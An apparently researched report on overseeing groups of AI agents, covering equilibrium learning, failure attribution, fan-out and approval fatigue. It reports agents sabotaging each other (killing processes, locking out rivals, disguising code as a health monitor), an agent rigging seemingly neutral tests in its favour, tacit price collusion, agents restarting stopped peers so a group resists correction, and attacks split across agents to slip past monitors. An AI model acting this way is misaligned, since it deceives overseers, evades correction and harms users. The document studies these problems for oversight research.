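A shared goal doesn't remove the problem. Suppose five agents have ten options each, and only one of the 100,000 joint choices succeeds while the rest are worth nothing. Any joint choice at least two changes away from the successful one is an equilibrium, because no single agent can improve it. Including the successful choice, the game has 99,955 equilibria, and all but that one are worthless. A search that improves one agent at a time would almost certainly stop at once, while finding the successful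 choice would take about 50,000 attempts on average. The small number of judgements in the table's second row is enough to find a stable team, but finding the best team can still take as many as trying every joint choice. This example is much worse than normal, because most real tasks give partial credit and pretrained agents start with sensible behaviour.

An owner who controls every agent doesn't need to guard against agents deviating out of self-interest, and can have people compare runs of the whole team. Data on what happens when one agent deviates are still useful, because agents fail one at a time and the owner will want to know what the rest of the team does then.

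Stability matters more when the agents have different owners, because nobody can order them all to cooperate. A platform that connects them can change the rules, such as the charge for grabbing in the test-machine example. Choosing good rules requires knowing what each principal would gain by departing and how good the outcome is overall. That can mean *m* + 1 labels per pair, with the last from someone who judges on behalf of the platform or the public.

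A Nash equilibrium also does not protect against two agents that deviate together. Covering every deviation by one agent or a pair takes 856 outcomes for five agents, instead of 46, and about 40 million for 1,000 agents. The lower count of 9*m* + 1 therefore no longer applies if collusion is a serious risk.

### Linear games and language models

Both papers on learning equilibria from preference data assume a linear game, where rewards are weighted sums of *d* features of the situation and the joint choice, and the same features determine what happens next. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* gives a practical reason for this assumption: the statistical tools for corrupted preferences didn't exist for more general rewards.

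The number of labels needed can depend on the number of agents through *d*, the number of features. In their two small games, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the four joint choices its own feature. Doing the same for five agents with ten options each would take 100,000 features, and the number of labels would grow with them. The linear model needs few labels only if a few features summarise what the whole group is doing. Pretraining supplies such features for a single answer. It might well supply them for a group too, since a language model's training data includes a great deal about negotiations and teamwork, but none of these papers tests that.

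Coverage is also hard to achieve with language. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train a model to play a game against a rival model, which it wins if people prefer its answers. Their guarantee for a fixed dataset requires something very like unilateral coverage, because the data must represent the best model's answers against those of any rival. To test whether this is realistic, they compared the answers of two related models, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, on 15,000 prompts. The average KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute their answers, was 456.4. That corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 10^198, so one model would practically never write the other's answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the coverage condition probably fails in practice.

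This may be too pessimistic. Their condition is about errors in predicting preferences, and a good preference model can predict correctly for answers whose exact wording was not in its training data. The same would be true of departures in a group, so annotators wouldn't need to see every way of grabbing a time slot if the reward model recognised grabbing. The number of judgements would then depend on how many kinds of departure there are and how well the reward model generalises within each kind. Zhang and colleagues leave language-model agents to future work, so forecasters have no measured value for either.

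## What must people judge in a group of agents that they need not judge in one?

When a single agent works for one person, people can judge its actions and its result. With a group, people must also judge the joint outcome, each agent's share in it, the agents' conduct towards each other, and the balance between principals who disagree. People who review actions one at a time often miss problems in all four of these areas. An expert needs roughly half an hour to work out what went wrong in one failed group run, and experts who read the same run often blame different steps.

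### The four objects of judgement

The joint outcome is what the agents produce together. In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, two of the older models each proposed about 900 code changes and completed few of them. Newer models completed most of theirs, but the games were still bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. Somebody has to play the games to discover these problems. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures raise no error. The agents finish normally and return something plausible but unusable, and people notice the problem only when they inspect the output.

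A single agent is responsible for its whole run, apart from bad tools or instructions. In a group, people must judge what each agent contributed to the success or failure, so that a developer can decide which agent to fix. A single score for the team doesn't show each agent's contribution, because an idle agent on a good team gets the same score as the agent that did the work.

Conduct is how agents treat each other. They may share information that other agents need, or they may deceive each other, sabotage each other or fix prices together. Agents can behave badly and still complete the task, so people have to judge conduct separately from the outcome.

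The balance between principals is about whose interests give way when the agents can't satisfy everyone. This question can also arise with a single assistant, if the company that deploys it and the person who uses it want different things. When one agent represents a buyer and another represents a seller, it arises in every deal.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each copy to rewrite it in a different language. None knew about the others at the start. There were 120 four-hour episodes per model.

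With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or nothing was settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

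A person who had to approve each action would probably have refused a script that kills a colleague's program, though a hurried reviewer might have missed the one that an agent planned to pass off as a system health monitor. But the sabotage happened because three people had given incompatible orders, and a reviewer could see that only by reading all three sets of instructions.

A truce can also be bad for the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their task. The agent assigned to Rust, a fast language, had thought beforehand about which tests would look neutral but favour Rust. Each concession looks cooperative on its own, but two of the three users lost what they had asked for, through a procedure none of them had approved.

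### Problems that single actions don't reveal

Three other experiments produced failures in which every individual action looked normal.

In the first, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this kind of market, called a Bertrand game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

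A person approving a single price would not have caught this, because matching a competitor's price is ordinary business. Even identical prices from every seller prove little, since sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. To tell collusion from competition, a person would need the wholesale price and every seller's prices over several rounds.

The second case came from an early version of the game-building experiment, in which all the agents started at once. Eighteen of the 30 agents gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Each choice is harmless on its own, and a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing them. The same agents would presumably also make the same bad decision, so audits of several copies are less informative than they look. Similar behaviour did more damage when agents shared a job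 queue. Each agent sent requests up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

The third experiment used a design from human psychology called a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while only one agent knew each fact that favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group voted for the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

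Those scores are about as bad as random voting. If four agents each toss a coin, at least three pick the better option in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%. Yet each vote is reasonable given what the voter had heard. The mistake is usually that an agent didn't mention a fact, or mentioned it once and gave in. A reviewer has to know what each agent knew, because a reviewer who sees only actions can't flag a message that an agent never sent.

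### Do safe agents make a safe group?

These results illustrate Anderson's more general argument that many safety properties don't carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous one that none of them has. Anderson made this argument in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026. Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that agents could combine into groups with dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has.

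Suppose every agent in a group stops when its owner tells it to, but also restarts any other agent that has stopped responding. The owner can stop each agent, but the group keeps running unless the owner stops them all at the same moment. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this problem. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can be impossible to correct even if each agent accepts correction.

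Dividing work among agents can create dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can split it into steps that each look innocent and give each step to a different agent. No agent sees enough to refuse, and a monitor that reads each agent's record separately doesn't see enough to detect the attack. Anderson reports that attackers have already done this, and cites work by Makins and colleagues in which individual monitoring agents failed to catch such attacks.

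The argument shows that safe agents can form an unsafe group, not that they usually do. Anderson is cautious about how strongly bad behaviour spreads between agents. In the best-known recent incident, the agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and the developer had switched off its monitoring for the test. He also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is currently easy to stop bad ideas from spreading between agents.

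Evidence that groups are more capable is mixed too. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Anthropic judged that the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token when those were excluded.

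The behaviour of individual models also matters, since replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos 5 turned most of the fights into truces. But in the hidden-profile votes, models that were nearly perfect alone did terribly in groups. So a developer can't assume that a test of one agent predicts how a group will behave, and needs people to judge at least some whole group runs to find out which properties carry over from one agent to a group.

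### Who caused the failure?

Researchers have studied an agent's share more than any other object of judgement. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the MAST dataset, which contains 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems. Six experts closely read 150 of the runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and listed the ways such systems fail. At first they disagreed about how to apply the list, and settling their differences on 15 runs took about 10 hours. After three rounds their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the same list with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against the experts.

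Identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure is harder than identifying the kind of failure, which is what MAST records. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts divided the runs between them, discussed the labels they were unsure of, and checked each other's work. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. If an agent had used a web browser, for example, the expert had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

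The best methods based on language models identified the right agent in 53.5% of the runs and the right step in 14.2%. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero. The methods were better at finding which agent made the most decisive errors overall. For one system, every method identified that agent, which may be all a developer needs to know before rewriting its instructions.

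The methods ran mainly on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and part of their poor score may come from how the dataset defines a right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read each of 289 runs and marked every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. In one example, an expert who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed a different step from an expert who accepted starting with code. When experts disagree this much, a model that disagrees with one official answer isn't necessarily wrong.

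Clear rules about responsibility seem to help experts agree. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had experts label 220 failed runs under a more specific rule. If one agent made a mistake and a second agent failed to catch it despite being assigned to, the second agent got the blame. Before any discussion, agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 16.2%, because In and colleagues let experts mark any number of steps. Still, a developer who writes down which agent must check what will probably get more consistent judgements.

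Reviewers also need to see both the inputs and the outputs of each agent. When models had full records, they identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of runs and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues estimate that, from outputs alone, people can't reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the Who&When runs. Companies whose agents deal with each other have this problem by default, because each sees only what the other's agent sends.

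Agreement is also lower on some questions about conduct. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly established the facts they were sharing, for instance by confirming a count before relying on it, and their kappa was only 0.398. Some of the difficulty comes from the length of the runs, even with a single agent. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in failed runs of customer-service and coding tasks. Their kappa was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120.

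### Labels that miss the cause

Annotators may agree on the wrong step. In Who&When, which error counts as decisive depends on what would have happened after a correction, which the experts could only imagine. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this for a single coding agent. They restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to see how its chance of success changed over the course of the run.

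A person with a software background, who didn't know the results, read 30 of these runs and marked the first mistake in 23. Two of the marks fell on the step where the chance of success dropped most, and 18 came later. Four AI judges did no better. Of their 162 labels, 7 fell on that step, 67 came before it and 88 came after it. At about two-thirds of the steps they marked, the chance of success didn't fall at all. The study had one human annotator and one kind of agent, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But an error is harder to locate in a group, because one agent can make the mistake and another can be the first to show it.

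Restarts cannot easily replace human judgement in groups of agents. Shen and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, because some programs print something different each time. If the agents had several owners, somebody would also need permission to restart them all.

Researchers can also get labels without human readers by creating errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a mistake. The error's location is therefore known, but models can learn to recognise the insertion. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained models on a part of this dataset where the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error. These models scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when ordinary reasoning was added after the error. Models without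 this training scored 56% to 59% and lost at most 9 points from the same change.

Models are getting better at assigning blame for naturally occurring failures too. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small open model and the software around it to this task. On the runs collected by Chen and colleagues, the adapted system named the right agent 14 percentage points more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model.

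### Human time per run

Three of these projects recorded enough to calculate how long experts need. The three experts behind Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours:

$$\frac{30.9+30.2+23.2}{184} \approx 0.46 \text{ hours} \approx 27 \text{ minutes per run}$$

| Source | Runs | Length of a run | Expert time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 150 | over 15,000 lines on average | at least 48 minutes |
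| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 | up to 130 steps | 27 minutes |
| In and colleagues | 289 | 8 or 33 steps on average | 72 minutes (24 for each of three experts) |

The MAST figure is calculated as if each of the six experts spent 20 hours, the minimum reported. Reading 15,000 lines in 48 minutes would require a pace of more than 300 lines a minute, so the experts must have skimmed or searched most of the text.

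In and colleagues also give separate times for short and long runs, which allow a rough estimate for larger groups. Runs of about 8 steps took each expert 14 minutes, and runs of about 33 steps took 31 minutes. A straight line through those two points gives

$$\text{minutes} \approx 8.6 + 0.68 \times \text{steps}$$

Ten agents that take 33 steps each produce 330 steps, which would take one expert almost four hours to read. That is about 7.5 times as long as a run of 33 steps would take. It would be ten times as long if reading time were proportional to length. The estimate relies on a line through only two averages, and they come from different kinds of systems. A reader keeping track of ten agents may well slow down, or may skim, as the MAST experts must have done.

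At the earlier price of $150 an hour, one expert's reading of an average run in the study by In and colleagues costs $60, and three readings cost $180. A generalist's comparison of two chatbot replies cost $5. In the inequality, *t* rises from five minutes to 24, and the work requires experts, who are scarcer than generalists.

These figures are for assigning blame. Judging the joint outcome can take much less work, for example if the agents had to find a single number that a person can look up. A developer who wants to train a team with one shared goal can often use outcome judgements, and ask for the slower judgements of blame only when the team keeps failing for reasons nobody understands.

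The number of runs that experts must read depends on how much detail the developer wants. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories, which it divided into 26 types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every category and about 81% of the types. Finding 99% of the types took 2,000 runs, because a few, such as one agent flattering another, are very rare. With three experts per run at the average above, 50 runs would take 60 hours and cost about $9,000, while 2,000 runs would take 2,400 hours and cost about $360,000. Any company that deploys groups of agents can afford the smaller sample. These figures exclude the work of finding the failed runs.

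### Finding an outcome that every principal accepts

Better evidence can settle many disagreements about blame, but it can't settle a conflict between principals who want different things. One approach to such a conflict is to look for an outcome that every principal finds good enough.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) calculates how many questions this takes if principals only answer yes or no. Each principal has a minimum standard that it never has to state. A proposal can be a mixture, such as using one policy on 60% of days and another on the rest. In the paper's example, three principals value three options as follows.

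| Principal | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The second principal rejects A on its own, the third rejects B and the first rejects C. But all three accept a mix in which the agents use A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%, which gives them 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32 on average, respectively.

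The simplest method starts with any mixture and asks each principal in turn. When one refuses, the method asks that principal about further mixtures, narrowing down the point at which a refusal becomes an acceptance, until it has worked out exactly which mixtures that principal would accept. It then picks a new mixture that suits every principal it has learned about so far, and starts asking again. With *n* principals, *k* options and values measured in steps of ε, the number of questions grows at most like

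$$n^2 + n\,k\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

If we leave out constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, three principals with three options and ε = 0.1 need about 40 answers, ten need about 200 and a hundred need about 11,000. Choo and colleagues also prove that for any method that always gives the right answer, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of principals.

A few hundred yes-or-no answers is little feedback compared with what finding an equilibrium can require in the worst cases, partly because the goal is easier. Everyone can accept a mixture even if an agent would still gain by departing from it. The method also relies on honest and consistent answers. A principal could overstate its minimum to get a better deal, and people may find it hard to say whether they accept a 60% chance of something.

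If no acceptable mixture exists, the method proves it. Asking the same people more questions would then waste their time, and the developer has to offer a new option, such as a second test machine.

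## How many running agents can one person supervise?

If a person has to answer each agent's questions, the number of agents they can supervise is roughly the time an agent works between contacts divided by the time each contact takes. In experiments with simulated robots, this number was between about one and nine. It is similar for coding agents if their users deal with every result. The limit does not apply when agents need no human input while they work. In November 2026, a team of 1,000 agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without a researcher directing them.

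### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study human control of robots call the number of robots one person can control at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a paper from 2004, give the formula

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command, until it stops or gets another command. Interaction time is how long the person spends on each contact, including the time to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing, decide what it should do next and give the command. A driver has to steer a car almost continuously, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

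The formula comes from setting the checking term *N · a · f · u* equal to one person. If an agent takes *a* actions per hour and a person checks a share *f* of them, the agent works for 1/(*a · f*) hours between checks. Each check takes *u* hours, so one person can supervise *N* = 1/(*a · f · u*) agents.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by having eight people at a time race for cash prizes, each steering up to 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get around it, and planning robots worked out a route past the obstacles they could sense. The table shows the average number of robots that each person kept active.

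| Maze | Simple | Bouncing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 35% obstacles, on a small screen that required scrolling | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

In the second maze, planning robots stayed active 3.3 times as long per command as simple ones, and people kept 3.5 times as many going. The formula predicts almost exactly that if each interaction takes the same time. However, people spend most of an interaction thinking, which the researchers couldn't time. They instead calculated interaction time from activity time and fan-out, and found that it was about the same for all three kinds of robot, which supports the formula only indirectly. In another race, the fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so people couldn't keep even one moving all the time.

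The formula overestimates fan-out if someone uses the time a robot *could* run alone. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) measured autonomy by "neglect time", the time a robot can run while its user ignores it. When Olsen and Wood estimated this by putting robots in random places and letting them run, they predicted a much higher fan-out than people achieved. Users saw trouble ahead and stepped in early, or set short goals because they didn't trust the robot with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit on fan-out. A forecast based on what agents can do in tests would probably overestimate fan-out in the same way.

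### When requests exceed the hour

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes a person five minutes. The fan-out is six. If agents continue with other parts of their task while they wait, each one sends two requests an hour.

Four agents send eight requests an hour, which take 40 minutes to answer, so the person can keep up. Ten agents send 20 requests, which would take 100 minutes. The person can answer only 12 of them, so the backlog grows by eight requests every hour. After an eight-hour day, 64 requests are still waiting, and answering them would take another five hours and 20 minutes.

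Delays become serious before the hour is full, because requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others. The average wait before the person starts on a request is then

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot s$$

where *s* is the average time per request and ρ is the share of the person's time that the requests take up.

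| Agents | Requests per hour | Minutes of work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 60 | grows without limit |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | grows without limit |

The decision takes another five minutes. A company that wants decisions within about ten minutes on average should therefore give each person only three of these agents, even though the fan-out is six.

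If the agents stop and wait for each answer, the backlog can't exceed the number of agents, but the extra agents don't increase output. With ten agents, each one would work for 30 minutes, wait for 15 and then get five minutes of attention. On average, only six of the ten would be working.

The person can also clear the backlog by hurrying. If each decision takes three minutes instead of five, 20 requests fit into an hour. A company that tracks only the number of answered requests would see that the reviewer keeps up with ten agents, but not that each decision got less thought.

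### What interaction does to the two times

Agents that affect each other tend to need a person more often. Suppose each pair of agents in the example has one conflict every four hours that a person must settle, such as two incompatible edits to the same file. Four agents form six pairs, so they send 9.5 requests an hour, which take 47.5 minutes to handle. Five agents form ten pairs and send 12.5 requests, which take more than an hour. One person can therefore supervise at most four agents, down from six. With ten agents, the 45 pairs would raise the total to about 31 requests and 156 minutes of work per hour.

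Each contact also takes longer, because the person settling a conflict has to understand what both agents were doing. Supervising more agents lengthens contacts somewhat even when the agents don't depend on each other. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots, people kept 4.44 of them active instead of 1.62, but the calculated interaction time rose by 39%. The researchers had expected this, since a person with more robots spends more time watching them and switching between them. If interaction between agents cut the 30 minutes to 15 and raised the five to 10, the fan-out would fall from six to 1.5.

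Agents can also reduce the need for human contact by answering each other's questions. A lead agent that explains unclear tasks to its helpers may save a person hundreds of interruptions. But a wrong answer from the lead can reach many helpers before any person sees it.

### How long coding agents work between contacts

The best field data come from Anthropic, whose February 2026 study of autonomy measured turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the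 only cause.

Users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Manual approval was the product's default setting at the time, which may explain part of the change. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

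Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has newer figures, from about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt led to an average of ten actions and about 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than 100 actions. People who seemed expert in the task got 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt, while novices got five actions and 600 words. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

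These figures allow a rough estimate of fan-out. If a user takes 30 seconds to look at a result and type the next instruction, a 45-second turn gives a fan-out of 1.5. A 45-minute turn with five minutes of contact gives a fan-out of nine. Both contact times are assumptions, and both are too short for reading all of an agent's output. At 240 words a minute, 2,400 words would take ten minutes, so a user who read everything would usually spend far longer reading than the agent spent working.

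The June figures exclude sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. They also end in April 2026, and agents have become more capable since then. The longest stretches of unsupervised work are therefore probably longer now than either study suggests.

### When more approvals make people less careful

The more permission prompts Claude Code users saw, the less attention they paid to each, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. It also reports that users approved about 93% of the prompts, or about 13 for every one they refused, which makes approving without reading an easy habit to acquire. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the actions may have been harmless.

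*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what this could do to safety. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be difficult. Turan judged that 83 of them should either require a person's approval or not run at all. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but after a certain number of reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

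| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A program that escalates every action can't let a dangerous one through on its own, but the reviewer must also attend to the harmless ones. Past a certain point, the reviewer makes more additional mistakes than the program would have made.

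The simulation involved no real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and they can take breaks. So the simulation shows how more escalation could make a system less safe, but a company can't use it to predict whether that happens after 25 approvals or 500.

The safest share to escalate also depends on how well the program tells dangerous actions from safe ones. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating 64% of the actions still meant 80 reviews, over three times what the reviewer could handle without fatigue. Escalating fewer would have been worse because the program was bad at telling the two apart, but a better program could ask the reviewer less often.

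Another remedy is to hire a second reviewer. If two people with a capacity of 25 each split all 125 actions, Turan's formula implies that they would miss about 23% of the dangerous ones, assuming these were spread evenly. One reviewer would miss at least 42%. The harm in the model comes from the number of reviews per person, so a company can still have people check every action if it hires enough reviewers.

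Reviewers would also have to agree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87, so a program tuned to the first would escalate far more actions than one tuned to the second. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

### Is it enough to be able to step in?

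Anthropic's autonomy study argues that effective oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require approving every action. Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve each one, because the extra work wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. It sells the agents and so benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on fatigue also supports its position.

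Critics agree that routine approvals work badly, but they doubt that users are in a position to intervene. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about what the system can do, can see clearly enough what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Better agents can make intervening harder, because people stop paying close attention to a system that is nearly always right.

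Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that supervising agents can erode the skills needed to supervise them. They rely mostly on research into earlier kinds of automation, where operators who rarely had to act fell out of practice and lost track of what was happening. Early studies of coding agents are consistent with this. Experienced developers sometimes assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent.

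The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% can't settle this dispute. It may well reflect active monitoring, as Anthropic believes, but some increase would appear even if experienced users watched no more closely than new ones. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. The rate also doesn't show how many of the turns that needed an interruption got one. A company could measure this by planting known mistakes in some runs and counting how many its users stop.

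The two sides disagree less about groups of agents. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes that supervising agents by interrupting them is much less likely to work as users move to multi-agent systems. Passi and Singh also consider such systems harder to oversee, because a failure can come from something that one agent didn't tell another. A person watching ten agents at once is less likely to notice when to step in, and may be looking at the wrong agent at the time.

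The critics recommend changes that take up working time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep practising their professional skills. Both works recommend that agents stop at selected moments so that a person can think. A company that followed this advice would have fewer agents per supervisor than the fan-out formula allows, because rest and practice also take up part of *H*.

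Poor supervision could also affect training. A developer who trains the next model on users' approvals would be treating clicks from people who have stopped reading as evidence of what users want. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop.

### Reviewing finished work

Programmers often let an agent work and then review the finished change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer's number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the project accepts them, rose about 1.7-fold. The company's own measure, which counts accepted pull requests and includes months in which an engineer produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

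Individual reviews did not get quicker to make up for this. AI adoption was associated with a roughly 12% increase in average review time. After the order to double output, review time did not clearly change further, but reviews had about 40% more comments. If reviewers spent the extra 12% working, total review work rose about 1.9-fold (1.7 × 1.12). A developer who used to spend one day a week on reviews would then need almost two.

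The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse. However, developers only reverse a change when somebody notices a problem.

In a company like this, the people who review changes are also the ones producing more of them. When everyone produces 1.7 times as many changes, each person's review load grows by the same factor, and no group of colleagues has spare hours for the extra reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also finds that spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting reviewers' time.

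Developers elsewhere describe the same imbalance. In the survey for *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code reviews. One participant complained that colleagues save time by producing content with AI, while others spend disproportionately more time correcting it. These are self-reports, and some participants still thought the trade-off worthwhile.

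### A proof that nobody had to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after reviewers had found a serious gap in his earlier version. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, dozens of agents translated a simplified form of that proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about 6 billion tokens.

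The researcher Tianyi Peng gave the agents occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform, designed by Peng and others, that showed them which statements still needed proofs. A person's work on the platform could thus help every agent at once, without anyone answering their questions individually.

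In November, Martin and four co-authors, including Peng, reported on the 1,000-agent team, which reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without that platform or any steering from a researcher. One agent led and 999 helped. The team used about 2 billion tokens, a third as many as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. It also had a head start, because Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved.

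At about 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of the team's output would take

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{250 \times 60} = 100{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

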